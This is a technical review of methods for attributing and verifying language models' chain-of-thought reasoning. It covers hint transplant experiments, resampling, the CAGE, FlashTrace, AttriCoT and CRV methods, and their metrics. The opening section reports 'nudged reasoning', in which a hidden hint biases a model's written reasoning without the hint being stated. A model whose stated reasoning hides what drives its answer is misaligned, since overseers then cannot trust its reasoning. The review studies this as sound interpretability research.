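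They then copied the first sentence of the trace, placed it after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the response 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. Because the new prompt has no hint for the model to attend to, the hint can affect the answer only through the copied sentences. This isolates the part of the hint's total effect that passes through the generated text.

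The share of hinted answers rose as the transplanted part got longer, usually gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The model without the hint didn't reject the transplanted reasoning as obviously flawed. Macar and colleagues therefore describe such traces as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases each choice of which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. They also found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. This could matter a lot because von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt help models recover from errors, and that accuracy fell when a paraphrase removed those expressions.

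*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an independent rerun published on a personal website, adds a control with no transplanted text. On 28 of the questions, the original 14-billion-parameter model gave the hinted answer 30% of the time in this control and 99% of the time with the complete trace. The rerun also found that 47 entries in the published data covered only 38 different questions.

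For the control, the rerun transplanted the 14-billion-parameter model's traces into two smaller models. In the one with 1.5 billion parameters, traces written with a hint raised the share of hinted answers from 30% to 93%, and traces that reached the correct answer without a hint raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 91%. The other small model also responded about equally to both kinds. So the rise shows that a model tends to follow the reasoning in its context, whether or not a hint produced it. The gradual shape of the rise may also be typical of traces on such questions in general. One could check this by transplanting traces in which the 14-billion-parameter model reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

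### How often one step decides

Any method that looks for the one sentence that settled the answer has trouble when the influence is gradual. Suppose the share of rollouts giving the hinted answer rises from 30% to 99% over 23 sentences, by three points each. With 100 rollouts at each position, the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring positions is about seven points when the share is near 50%. No single step would stand out from the noise, although together the steps determine the answer, and whichever sentence ranked highest would do so mostly by luck. Detecting a three-point step with reasonable confidence would take more than 2,000 rollouts per position.

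In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) looked for consequential steps in a much larger set of traces. They define a step's importance as the change in the probability that the model ends with the answer it originally gave. Unlike a KL divergence, this measure shows the direction of the change, and it needs no similarity filter. They ran 50 rollouts from each step and counted a step as consequential if they could be confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

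Such steps exist but are rare. In one geometry trace, a step questioning whether a point was misplaced led to a sign error, and the probability of the final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. In Qwen3-1.7B, about 2% of steps were consequential with reasoning mode off, and the proportion was lower with it on. When the reasoning model reached a wrong answer, it did so gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. With reasoning mode off, models of three sizes reached wrong answers suddenly somewhat more often than gradually. A search for one decisive step may therefore be most likely to fail in long reasoning traces.

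Du and colleagues also tested hints, but left them in the prompt. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 everyday moral disputes. Without a hint, 58% of traces contained at least one consequential step. With a hint favouring one side, only 15% did, because the answer was usually settled from the beginning. This can be consistent with the transplant result, where the written reasoning had a very strong effect, since a hint and the reasoning it produces may each be enough to give the answer. In that case, changing a sentence would affect the answer only once the hint is removed.

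### Many traces of one prompt

Small effects are easier to measure by combining many traces than by studying one trace in depth. Macar and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job, based on their résumés. They chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied and made four versions of each, with names stereotypical of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They generated 500 traces for each version and ran one rollout from each sentence. They then sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning and measured how much the interview rate changed on average after a sentence from each cluster.

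Remarks that the only decision was whether to interview the candidate raised the interview rate for all eight résumés, by 1 to 7.5 percentage points. Most other effects were smaller and less consistent. Thought Branches reports that calling a candidate overqualified strongly encouraged rejection, but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the interview rate by about one point for four résumés. If a cluster contained one sentence from each of a résumé's 2,000 traces, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, so many of the listed effects could be noise.

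The clusters give some evidence about bias. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men also tended to favour an interview, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate regression, the sentences in a trace accounted for 77.5% of the effect of the candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender on the decision. That share may be too high, because the regression doesn't use resampling and can't distinguish sentences that influence a decision from those that report it.

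*Global CoT analysis* takes 1,000 traces of one prompt and merges sentences with similar meanings into the nodes of a graph, so that each trace becomes a path. It then used the graph to predict from a partial trace how often the model would finish with the correct answer. The graph did about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro given 20 sample traces, but neither was much better than always predicting 50%. A coarser version, which tracks strategies, found only two main strategies for the base-16 problem from *Thought Anchors*, converting to decimal and counting bits per digit. Many traces switched back and forth between the two, so deleting one sentence about a strategy is unlikely to remove that strategy from such a trace.

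An early version of the pipeline merged any two sentences that were similar enough, so chains of similar pairs put unrelated sentences in the same cluster. The researchers fixed this by requiring every sentence in a cluster to resemble all the others. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which combines the steps of several traces into one weighted graph, uses a language model to check that the steps in a cluster are equivalent.

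In *SliceGraph*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) compare traces by neuron activity rather than text. They took 64 traces for each combination of 318 problems and three models, cut them into pieces of 256 tokens, and linked pieces in which many of the same neurons were highly active. For 85.5% of the combinations, correct traces with the same answer fell into more than one family of routes. Human judges saw a different strategy in only about half of the pairs from different families, so these distinctions are finer than the ones people usually make. The same graph built from text embeddings produced a usable map for only 21 of the 954 combinations. Resilience and counterfactual++ rely on text embeddings to decide whether an idea has returned, so they may treat two lines of reasoning as the same when the computation behind them differs.

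## CAGE, FlashTrace and AttriCoT: passing credit back through the generated text

Resampling shows how a trace could have gone differently, but it takes thousands of rollouts. Several faster methods use only the trace the model wrote. They divide the text into tokens, sentences or paragraphs and score how strongly each piece depends on each earlier one. These scores form a graph whose nodes are pieces of text rather than features. Unlike in an attribution graph, the words the model wrote have incoming edges, so one can follow a path from the answer back through the reasoning to the prompt. Among these methods, FlowTracer uses attention weights as edges, while CAGE, FlashTrace and AttriCoT get their edges in other ways.

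### Summing credit over paths

CAGE stands for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, designed it to find out which parts of a prompt an output depends on. (Their "attribution graph" contains no features, so "text graph" would be a clearer name.)

The usual way to explain a whole answer starts with a base method, which scores how much the earlier text influenced one generated token. One such method replaces an earlier sentence with filler tokens and measures how much less probable the generated token becomes. Researchers apply the base method to each token of the answer and add up the scores for the prompt. This discards the scores for the model's own earlier text, even though the answer may depend almost entirely on that text after a long chain of thought.

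CAGE keeps those scores. It applies the base method to every generated token, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest so that the weights into each generated token sum to one. It then moves credit from each generated token to the earlier tokens that token depends on, in proportion to these weights, until all the credit is on the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, P1 and P2, and the model writes two more, G1 and G2. The edge weights below are invented.

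| Edges into | From P1 | From P2 | From G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | none |
| G2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The usual approach explains G2 by its direct edges from the prompt, 0.1 and 0.3, so P2 looks three times as important as P1. CAGE adds the paths that run through G1:

credit of P1 = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

credit of P2 = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

P1 now gets the larger credit, because G2 depends mostly on G1, and G1 depends mostly on P1. The two credits sum to one because G1 passed on all the credit it received.

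In a longer text, a path can run through many generated tokens. As in the pruning of attribution graphs, CAGE adds up the powers of the matrix of edge weights, A, to cover paths of every length:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward in time. (Walker and Ewetz also print an expanded sum for a single token that includes at most one intermediate token. It gives the same result in this example but would miss longer paths.)

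When Walker and Ewetz removed the two constraints on the edges, the totals exploded along long paths, and negative scores made the signs flip back and forth. But with the constraints, CAGE doesn't record when a sentence made later text less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as an account of the model's internal computation.

### A gain of 134% in coverage

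Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, treating each sentence as one unit of text. The largest gains were on arithmetic word problems with added copies of the sentence "Unrelated sentence." The credit should go to the real sentences. Their metric, attribution coverage, is the proportion of real sentences whose share of the credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With four real sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence needs between 12.5% and 37.5% of the credit to count.

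CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average and increased it in 17 of the 20 combinations of base method and model. The largest gain was 134%, from 0.196 to 0.458, for Qwen 3 4B with ReAGent, a base method that replaces text with another model's guesses. Gains depended heavily on the base method, averaging 84% for ReAGent and 90% for replacing sentences with filler, but only 4% to 15% for the other three.

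Coverage is a poor metric. In the published example, every second sentence is a distractor. If four of seven sentences were real, an attribution that gave every sentence equal credit would give each about 14%. That is within the range, so this useless attribution would have a perfect coverage of 1. Passing credit along many paths tends to even it out, which could raise coverage even if the paths are wrong.

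The deletion tests are better evidence. They remove the prompt's sentences one after another, from most credited to least, and track the probability of the model's original output. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly. A metric called RISE measures the area under the probability curve, so lower is better, and a variant called MAS adds a penalty if the sizes of the scores don't match the sizes of the drops. CAGE scored better than the usual approach in all 120 comparisons, which cover three datasets. The average improvement was 11% to 16%, depending on the dataset and models, and the largest was 37%. Some of the differences are tiny (0.185 against 0.184 in one case) and the comparisons share models and prompts, but 120 out of 120 is still unlikely to be luck.

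### FlashTrace: attributing a whole span at once

CAGE runs its base method for every generated piece of text, which becomes slow for long traces. A standard method that attributes M output tokens to a context of N tokens makes M × N comparisons between vectors with thousands of entries. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one gradient-based method could take more than 10 hours to explain a single generation of 5,000 tokens.

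A pilot study by Pan and colleagues also found that attribution gives most of the credit for an answer to the reasoning before it. They had Qwen3-8B trace the value of a variable through a long text, then attributed its answer to all the preceding tokens. The reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. When the model answered directly, the top-ranked 10% of input tokens included 26% of the relevant ones, but when it reasoned first, they included less than 10%. The study used a single example, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern is unsurprising because an answer depends most directly on the text just before it.

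Their method, FlashTrace, attributes a whole span of output at once. In an attention head, source token j contributes α_ij × v_j to target token i, where α_ij is the attention weight and v_j is a vector that depends only on the source. The total contribution to all targets in the span is therefore

Σ α_ij × v_j = v_j × Σ α_ij.

Suppose three output tokens attend to a source with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. FlashTrace adds these to get 0.6 and handles the source's vector once instead of three times. Adding the weights still takes M × N steps, but these involve single numbers and take very little time.

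FlashTrace then compares the source's total contribution Z with Y, the sum of the target tokens' internal representations:

score = max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖),

where ‖Y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Y. If Y is (3, −1) and Z is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. The drawback is that opposite contributions to different targets can cancel out before the comparison. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't see it harm their results.

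To recover the credit that the reasoning absorbed, FlashTrace repeats the procedure in what the paper calls hops. The first pass attributes the answer. The next pass attributes the reasoning tokens, each weighted by the credit it got in the first. If ρ₀ is the share of credit that went to the reasoning in the first pass, and ρ₁ the share in the second, then the credit of the input is

w = w₀ + ρ₀ × w₁ + ρ₀ × ρ₁ × w₂ + …,

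where w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the input's credit in successive passes. Suppose the answer gives 10% of its credit to the input and 90% to the reasoning, and the reasoning gives 40% to the input and 60% to other reasoning. After one hop, the input has 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46% of the credit. The other 54% is still on the reasoning, and FlashTrace leaves it there, because it uses only one hop by default. CAGE would continue until all of it reached the prompt.

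### Speed and accuracy

FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds on a target span of 5,000 tokens, while the fastest competing method, information flow routes (IFR), took more than 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of over 130 times. The input in this test was only 100 tokens long, so nearly all of the work was in the span. FlashTrace saves little time when the answer is short. On questions with 2,048 tokens of context, it took 3.6 seconds and IFR took 5.1. Another method, AttnLRP, took only 1.2 seconds, but its attributions were much worse.

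FlashTrace gives up a little accuracy for this speed. On MorehopQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, Pan and colleagues compared it with a version that follows every reasoning token separately. That version took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace, but had a better RISE score of 0.116, compared with 0.128 (lower is better).

FlashTrace did best on the variable-tracking task, where the relevant statements are known. It ranked 51% to 76% of the tokens in those statements in the top tenth of the input, while no other method ranked more than 25% of them there. On tasks that only require finding facts in a long text, it was usually close to IFR and occasionally worse. On competition mathematics, its RISE score was barely better than IFR's (0.348 against 0.354), but the gap in MAS was larger (0.446 against 0.490). These tests mostly used about 100 examples per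 task, and the model had answered all of them correctly.

Pan and colleagues also list two situations in which FlashTrace fails. If the evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, none of them gets much credit. Formatting and connecting words can get more credit than their meaning deserves, which seems similar to the way punctuation marks dominate FlowTracer's rankings.

### The benefit of following the paths

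The paper's own comparison on MorehopQA suggests that the recursive hops don't matter a lot, even though they are the part of FlashTrace that goes back through the reasoning. Lower scores are better.

| Hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

One hop improves MAS by about 2% and makes RISE slightly worse, which doesn't support Pan and colleagues' claim that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness. FlashTrace beats IFR on this dataset even with no hops (0.146 against 0.228), so most of its advantage there must come from attributing the whole span. If anything, the test should favour the hop, because it scores the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer.

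The hop moves credit from the reasoning to the input. But a deletion test depends mainly on the order of the input tokens, which may already be about right after the first pass. Absorption lowers all of their scores but doesn't necessarily change their order. Longer paths may matter more for variable tracking, where the answer depends on a chain of assignments, but the published comparison covers only MorehopQA.

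The evidence for following paths is better in models that take images as well as text. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, which sums over all paths with nearly the same formula as CAGE but can use a discount factor to give longer paths less weight. In one example, the model's reasoning depends on an officer's cap in a picture. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the single strongest path ranked it 51st, and summing over all paths ranked it 2nd. Many weak paths ran from the cap through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

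When Yuan and colleagues ranked image and text tokens together, dropping VTRACE's indirect paths worsened the deletion score across their tests from 0.187 to 0.273. That is a much bigger difference than in FlashTrace, but part of it may be due to weak direct edges. Without its indirect paths, VTRACE did worse than IFR, an older method that also doesn't follow paths through the generated text and averaged about 0.25 in their main comparison. For images alone, dropping the paths made less difference (0.327 to 0.362).

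### AttriCoT: deleting one unit at a time

AttriCoT, the method that *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* proposes as a cheaper alternative to resampling, comes from a team at IBM Research. It needs only the probabilities of a given text, not the model's internal activity. It first divides the text into units, such as the sentences of a mathematics question and the paragraphs of the reasoning. For each generated unit t, it takes the average log probability of the unit's tokens, L_t, and models it as a sum:

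L_t = Σ b_j × (1 if unit j is present, 0 if not) + c_t + u_t,

where j runs over all earlier units, c_t is a constant and u_t is whatever the sum fails to explain. The coefficient b_j is the importance of unit j for unit t. The team calls this a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that state how each variable depends on the ones that cause it.

To estimate the coefficients, AttriCoT deletes one unit, runs the model once over the remaining text, and records the new log probabilities of all later units. It then puts that unit back and deletes the next one. A prompt of 5 units followed by 100 generated units requires 105 forward passes, plus one for the original text. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units, even though AttriCoT produces a score for every pair of units.

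If the average log probability of a paragraph is −0.2 per token with the full text and −0.9 after deleting an earlier unit, that unit gets a score of 0.7. The paragraph's tokens are then about twice as likely, on average, when the unit is present (e^0.7 ≈ 2). The default version deletes only one unit at a time, so the best-fitting coefficients in the equations are simply these differences. The equations only become useful when the researchers also delete pairs of units. Unlike CAGE, AttriCoT keeps negative scores, so it can show that an earlier unit made a later one less likely.

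The team tested the scores on five datasets (two of mathematics problems, two of knowledge questions and one of logic puzzles) and four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. For each generated unit, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the generated unit's log probability fell. The main competing method was an adaptation of attention suppression from *Thought Anchors* that deletes units in the same way but scores the effects by KL divergence.

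AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, and the exception was nearly a tie. Its largest margin was 21%, but its margins on the logic puzzles were all below 4%. On grade-school mathematics, the paper reports improvements of up to 15–30% over the *Thought Anchors* method. The margins there were 3% to 19% against the stronger of the two *Thought Anchors* versions tested, which leaves out the logarithm of the KL divergence. Asking a language model to rank the units worked much worse, even with a 120-billion-parameter model.

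The test favours AttriCoT because a unit's score is the same drop that the test measures when only that unit is deleted. AttriCoT's ranking is therefore the best possible for single deletions. The result is informative only about deleting several units together, where it shows that the effects add up well enough for the ranking to be useful.

When a model states a result twice, deleting one unit at a time gives both statements low scores, as does resampling a single sentence. AttriCoT's extended version also deletes random pairs of units, with as many pairs as there are units. For 105 units, that is 105 of 5,460 possible pairs, so a particular pair of repeated statements has only about a 2% chance of being deleted together. This may be why the extended version improved the test results by only about 1% or less in nearly every case.

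The scores suggest that a unit's importance usually drops quickly over the next few units and then levels off. They also suggest that the prompt tends to matter most at the start of the reasoning, then less, and then often more again past the middle. The team thinks the model may be checking its answer against the question at that point, but hasn't confirmed this.

### One written trace and the traces that could have followed

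All these edges depend on the text the model wrote. AttriCoT deletes a paragraph but keeps every later word, including words the model would not have written without that paragraph. CAGE's perturbation methods do the same with sentences. Multiplying edges along a path still only measures how strongly the parts of this particular text are connected. Resampling is what measures how the text and the answer would change.

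Suppose a model proposes a formula, applies it and gets 12. Deleting the proposal makes the written calculation much less likely, and deleting the calculation makes "12" less likely, so a text graph has a strong path from the proposal to the answer. But when the model resamples from just before the proposal, it lists the cases instead in 80 of 100 rollouts and still gets 12 almost every time. The graph correctly describes how the model reached 12 in the original trace, even though the rollouts show that it didn't need the formula to get there.

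AttriCoT may also give an important sentence a low score, because it averages log probabilities over tokens and a model often makes a decision at a single token. Suppose a remark of doubt raises the probability that the next sentence begins with "Actually" from 5% to 60%, which can change the rest of the trace. If the remark doesn't affect how predictable the other 28 tokens of that sentence are, removing it lowers the average log probability by only ln(0.6/0.05)/29, or about 0.09. A sentence that merely introduces a name could easily score higher, since the name might recur throughout the text.

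A path can also connect a source to a later sentence that doesn't depend on it. For example, a prompt might give a price and a customer's name. The model writes a sentence that depends 90% on the price and 10% on the name, and a later sentence takes only the name from it. CAGE would still give the price 90% of the credit passed through that link, because multiplying edges assumes that whatever a sentence passes on has the same mix of sources as the whole sentence. An attribution graph can keep the price and the name apart because it has separate features for them.

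This problem may affect one of CAGE's own examples. The prompt contains five facts, and the model must list three. The graph assigns some of the credit for the second and third items to the fact listed first. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has used to avoid repeating it. That may be right, but the same credit would appear if the later items depended on the first only for the format of the list.

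The deletion tests can't settle such questions because they keep the text fixed too. They score CAGE, FlashTrace, VTRACE and AttriCoT on how improbable the original text becomes, not on whether the model would reach a different answer. Deleting the customer's name from the prompt would make every later mention of it improbable, yet the total price would stay the same. This is why *Thought Branches* argues for resampling the later text. The AttriCoT paper accepts the difference and aims only to explain the specific steps that a user sees, which is a reasonable goal.

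FlowTracer's intervention test is an exception, because Dong and colleagues let the model generate again after blocking attention to some tokens. Blocking the 20% of tokens with the highest flow changed whether the answer was correct in 14.9% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random tokens and 0.5% for those with the lowest flow. The same kind of test would work for the other methods. For example, one could score the traces from *Thought Anchors*, whose rollouts are public, with AttriCoT and check whether the sentences it ranks highest are the ones that change the answer when the model replaces them.

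## Circuit-based Reasoning Verification: a feature graph for every reasoning step

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) uses attribution graphs of features, unlike CAGE and similar methods. It builds one graph for every reasoning step, so a trace of 144 sentences needs 144 graphs instead of more than 4,000. A program reduces each graph to a list of numbers, and a classifier uses them to predict whether the step is wrong, so nobody has to read the graphs. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct and faulty steps leave different "structural fingerprints" in their graphs. The team, mostly from Meta, released the work in October 2025 and gave a talk on it at ICLR 2026.

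### From a step to a list of numbers

Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking would make a single step harder to study. They trained a separate transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLP layers. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps the 128 most active ones for each token.

The model writes a solution, and a simple text pattern splits it into steps. To build a step's graph, the method searches greedily backward from the output. It starts with up to ten candidates for the next token and finds the features and input tokens that contribute most to them. Then it finds the strongest contributors to those features, and so on back to the input. The team used the circuit-tracer library and capped each graph at 4,096 feature nodes.

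CRV builds the graph at the last token of the step, so it explains what comes after the step. If the step ends in "7 * 14 = 98", the graph doesn't explain why the model multiplied or why it wrote 98, because those tokens are already root nodes.

After pruning the graph at the usual 80% threshold, CRV computes three groups of numbers:

- Global statistics include the count of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy (spread) of the next-token probabilities.
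- Node statistics include how active the features are, how much they influence the output and which layers they are in.
- Topological statistics describe the connections, such as the length of the shortest path from the input to the output.

One of the topological numbers is the density, the share of possible edges that exist. For a graph with n nodes and E edges,

density = E / (n × (n − 1)).

In Zhao and colleagues' ICLR poster, pruned graphs for school math problems have roughly 1,750 to 2,750 feature nodes and densities of 0.20 to 0.32. A graph with 2,250 nodes and a density of 0.26 has about 1.3 million edges, so the only practical way to use thousands of these graphs is to summarize them statistically.

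The classifier is a gradient boosting model, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs are only the summary numbers, not the meanings of the features. It could learn, for instance, that wrong steps tend to have denser graphs, but it couldn't detect that an addition feature was active when the problem called for multiplication.

### Labelling the steps

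Zhao and colleagues used three tasks. In one, the model evaluates generated Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", and in another it evaluates generated arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers. The third is GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged every step. The team also checked steps for the generated expressions automatically. After each step, they asked the model to write out the simplified expression and compared its value with that of the original. For (3 + 5) × 2, the first step should leave 8 × 2, which also equals 16. They kept only steps on which the judge and the automatic check agreed.

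This left about 127,000 Boolean steps, 155,000 arithmetic steps and 8,700 GSM8K steps, of which 0.2%, 1.2% and 6.6% respectively were wrong. The Boolean test set, a fifth of the Boolean steps, contains only about 50 or 60 wrong steps, so the Boolean scores are imprecise.

GSM8K has no automatic check, so its labels depend on the judge alone. Four of the researchers reviewed about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps and agreed with the judge on 84%. But because most steps are correct, even two careless annotators would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26 between humans and the judge and 0.42 between humans (1 is perfect agreement).

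Most disagreements were about steps that came after a mistake. Such a step can be correct given the text before it and still not help solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues therefore cut off every solution after its first wrong step.

### Scores and transfer between tasks

The main metric is AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The baselines include black-box methods, which use only output probabilities or logits, and methods that use internal activity, including ordinary probes.

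| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best black-box method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best activation-based method | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| CRV trained on Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| CRV trained on all three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

When CRV trains and tests on the same task, it beats every other method by a wide margin, so the graphs clearly carry information about errors. But even the arithmetic score is far from good enough for practical use. To catch 95% of wrong arithmetic steps, CRV has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 and raise about 3,700 false alarms. To catch the same share of errors on GSM8K, it would flag 80% of the correct steps, which is hardly better than checking everything. Zhao and colleagues say they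 intend CRV as a scientific instrument, not a practical verifier.

The probes look suspiciously weak. On arithmetic they scored 0.54, much worse than the 0.76 of a simple formula applied to the model's output scores. For Boolean expressions and GSM8K, the best layer for a probe was the embedding layer, which only records which words the step contains. This suggests the probes had trouble learning from so few errors, so their low scores are weak evidence about whether the model's activity contains the information needed to detect errors. The choice of classifier can't fully explain the low scores, because logistic regression on CRV's graph statistics reached 0.74 on GSM8K.

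CRV transfers poorly to tasks it wasn't trained on. Two of the six transfers are worse than guessing, and only the one from arithmetic to Boolean beats the best competing method. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different error signatures. This may be right, but differences in text length could also explain the poor transfer. Many of the numbers CRV uses depend on text length, so a threshold learned on short arithmetic solutions could be meaningless for word problems. Rescaling the numbers by text length would help to tell these explanations apart.

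### Mechanism, difficulty or length

According to the poster, the total count of active features best separates correct from wrong GSM8K steps, with the two averages 0.86 standard deviations apart. But each token can have at most 128 active features in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 in all, so the count roughly measures how much text the model has processed. The plotted range of 0.5 to 2 million features corresponds to about 120 to 490 tokens. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare CRV with a classifier that uses only the length, which seems like the most important missing baseline.

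The topological statistics, which describe the graph's structure in the narrow sense, also matter least. On arithmetic, removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the global statistics lowered it to 0.90 and removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.88.

Zhao and colleagues also built each graph at the last token before the step, when the model hadn't written any of it. On GSM8K this worked just as well (0.703 against 0.702). The classifier can't be detecting a faulty calculation there, since the calculation hasn't happened yet. It may be detecting a bad plan, a hard problem or a long text. On arithmetic, the score rose from 0.86 before the step to 0.92 after it, so the finished step does add some information. But that information could reflect the model's reaction to a mistake it has just written, rather than the process that caused the mistake. The paper claims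 a consistent advantage for graphs built after the step, but they scored higher in only five of the nine comparisons across tasks and metrics.

Difficulty is a serious worry for all methods of this kind. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes a classifier's AUROC across many problems as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems,

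where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same problem. Suppose λ is 1%, and a classifier recognizes hard problems (0.9 between problems) but can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem (0.5). Its pooled score is still 0.896. Bulut closely reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of an attempt. It scored 0.85 across problems and 0.50 within them.

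Bulut studied whole attempts and didn't test CRV. Zhao and colleagues evaluated CRV separately on arithmetic expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators, and it outperformed the other methods each time, so it isn't merely detecting long expressions. This is only a partial defence, because steps within one expression also differ in difficulty. For example, multiplying −9 by 54 is harder than adding 5 and 9.

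Testing CRV within single solutions wouldn't settle the matter either. The team cut each solution after its first mistake, so the wrong step is always the last one, and a classifier that measured only the length of the text up to each step could pick it out every time. A fair test would compare steps at the same position in several attempts at the same problem.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a similar control for ordinary probes. It shuffles the labels among internal states at the same position and trains a second probe on them, so this probe can learn only how often each position leads to success. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC, so a model's activity can carry information beyond position. But in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026),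 no single probe of a 4-billion-parameter model located the failing step better than a rule based on length, although noisy labels may partly explain this result.

Other researchers have found average differences between the graphs of right and wrong answers. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three question sets that a model answers from retrieved documents. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single central node. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports average differences between the graphs of 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images. But averages may not help explain a particular failure. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analyzed failures on realistic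 benchmarks and found no single structural measure that separated them into clear types.

### Two interventions on single features

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct wrong steps by changing one feature. They report two cases, both in arithmetic, and both worked.

In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 correctly, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7, which gave 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the classifier's most important numbers pointed to an unusually active feature in a late layer. The researchers traced this to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the mistake and set the feature to zero. The model then added 7 to get 21, multiplied by 7 and gave the right answer, 147.

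In the second example, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly reached 41 inside the brackets, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. This time the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before the faulty step. The model then multiplied −1 by 41 and answered −41.

These features clearly can change the model's next step. The evidence that CRV's fingerprints cause errors is much weaker, because the classifier uses summary statistics and a person had to choose the feature by its meaning. Two successes show that such a correction is possible, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how many corrections they attempted, how often changing some other feature would also have worked, or whether the same interventions would spoil correct steps.

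The intervention in the first case is also fairly shallow. A feature in the last layer has no later attention layer to carry its effect to other positions, so it can only raise or lower the scores of candidates for the next token. The original step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add", so lowering the score of "Multiply" directly might have worked just as well. Once "Add" was in the text, the model generated the rest of the step based on it.

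Guo and colleagues tested their intervention on a whole dataset. Their graphs suggested that wrong answers rely too early on the retrieved documents, so in early layers they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. They also strengthened the connection between question and answer in later layers. On 667 questions with misleading documents mixed in, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. The gain is modest, but testing on a whole dataset gives better evidence of how often an intervention works than two hand-picked examples can. A comparison with equally large but arbitrary changes in attention would make the result more convincing.

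### Mistakes inherited from earlier steps

CRV treats each step separately and takes everything before it as given. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the model has to evaluate

not ((False or (True and False)) or (True or False)).

The correct answer is False. When the model copies the expression in its second step, it drops a pair of brackets, so "not" applies only to the first half. Every later calculation is correct for the altered expression, and the model ends with "True or True = True".

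In a graph for that last line, the altered expression would consist of root nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model lost the brackets. The graph for the second step doesn't show this either, because CRV builds it after the model has copied the expression. The researcher would need a graph for the token where the bracket should have been.

If the classifier were reliable, it could still help by flagging the second step as the first one that went wrong. One could run it over the whole solution and look for the earliest high score. But training and testing both leave out the steps after the first mistake, so the published scores don't show how CRV would classify those steps. It might flag them because the model's activity is unusual on a corrupted text, or pass them because each calculation is valid. The team already has the discarded steps, so it could test this.

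### Cost and a version for longer text

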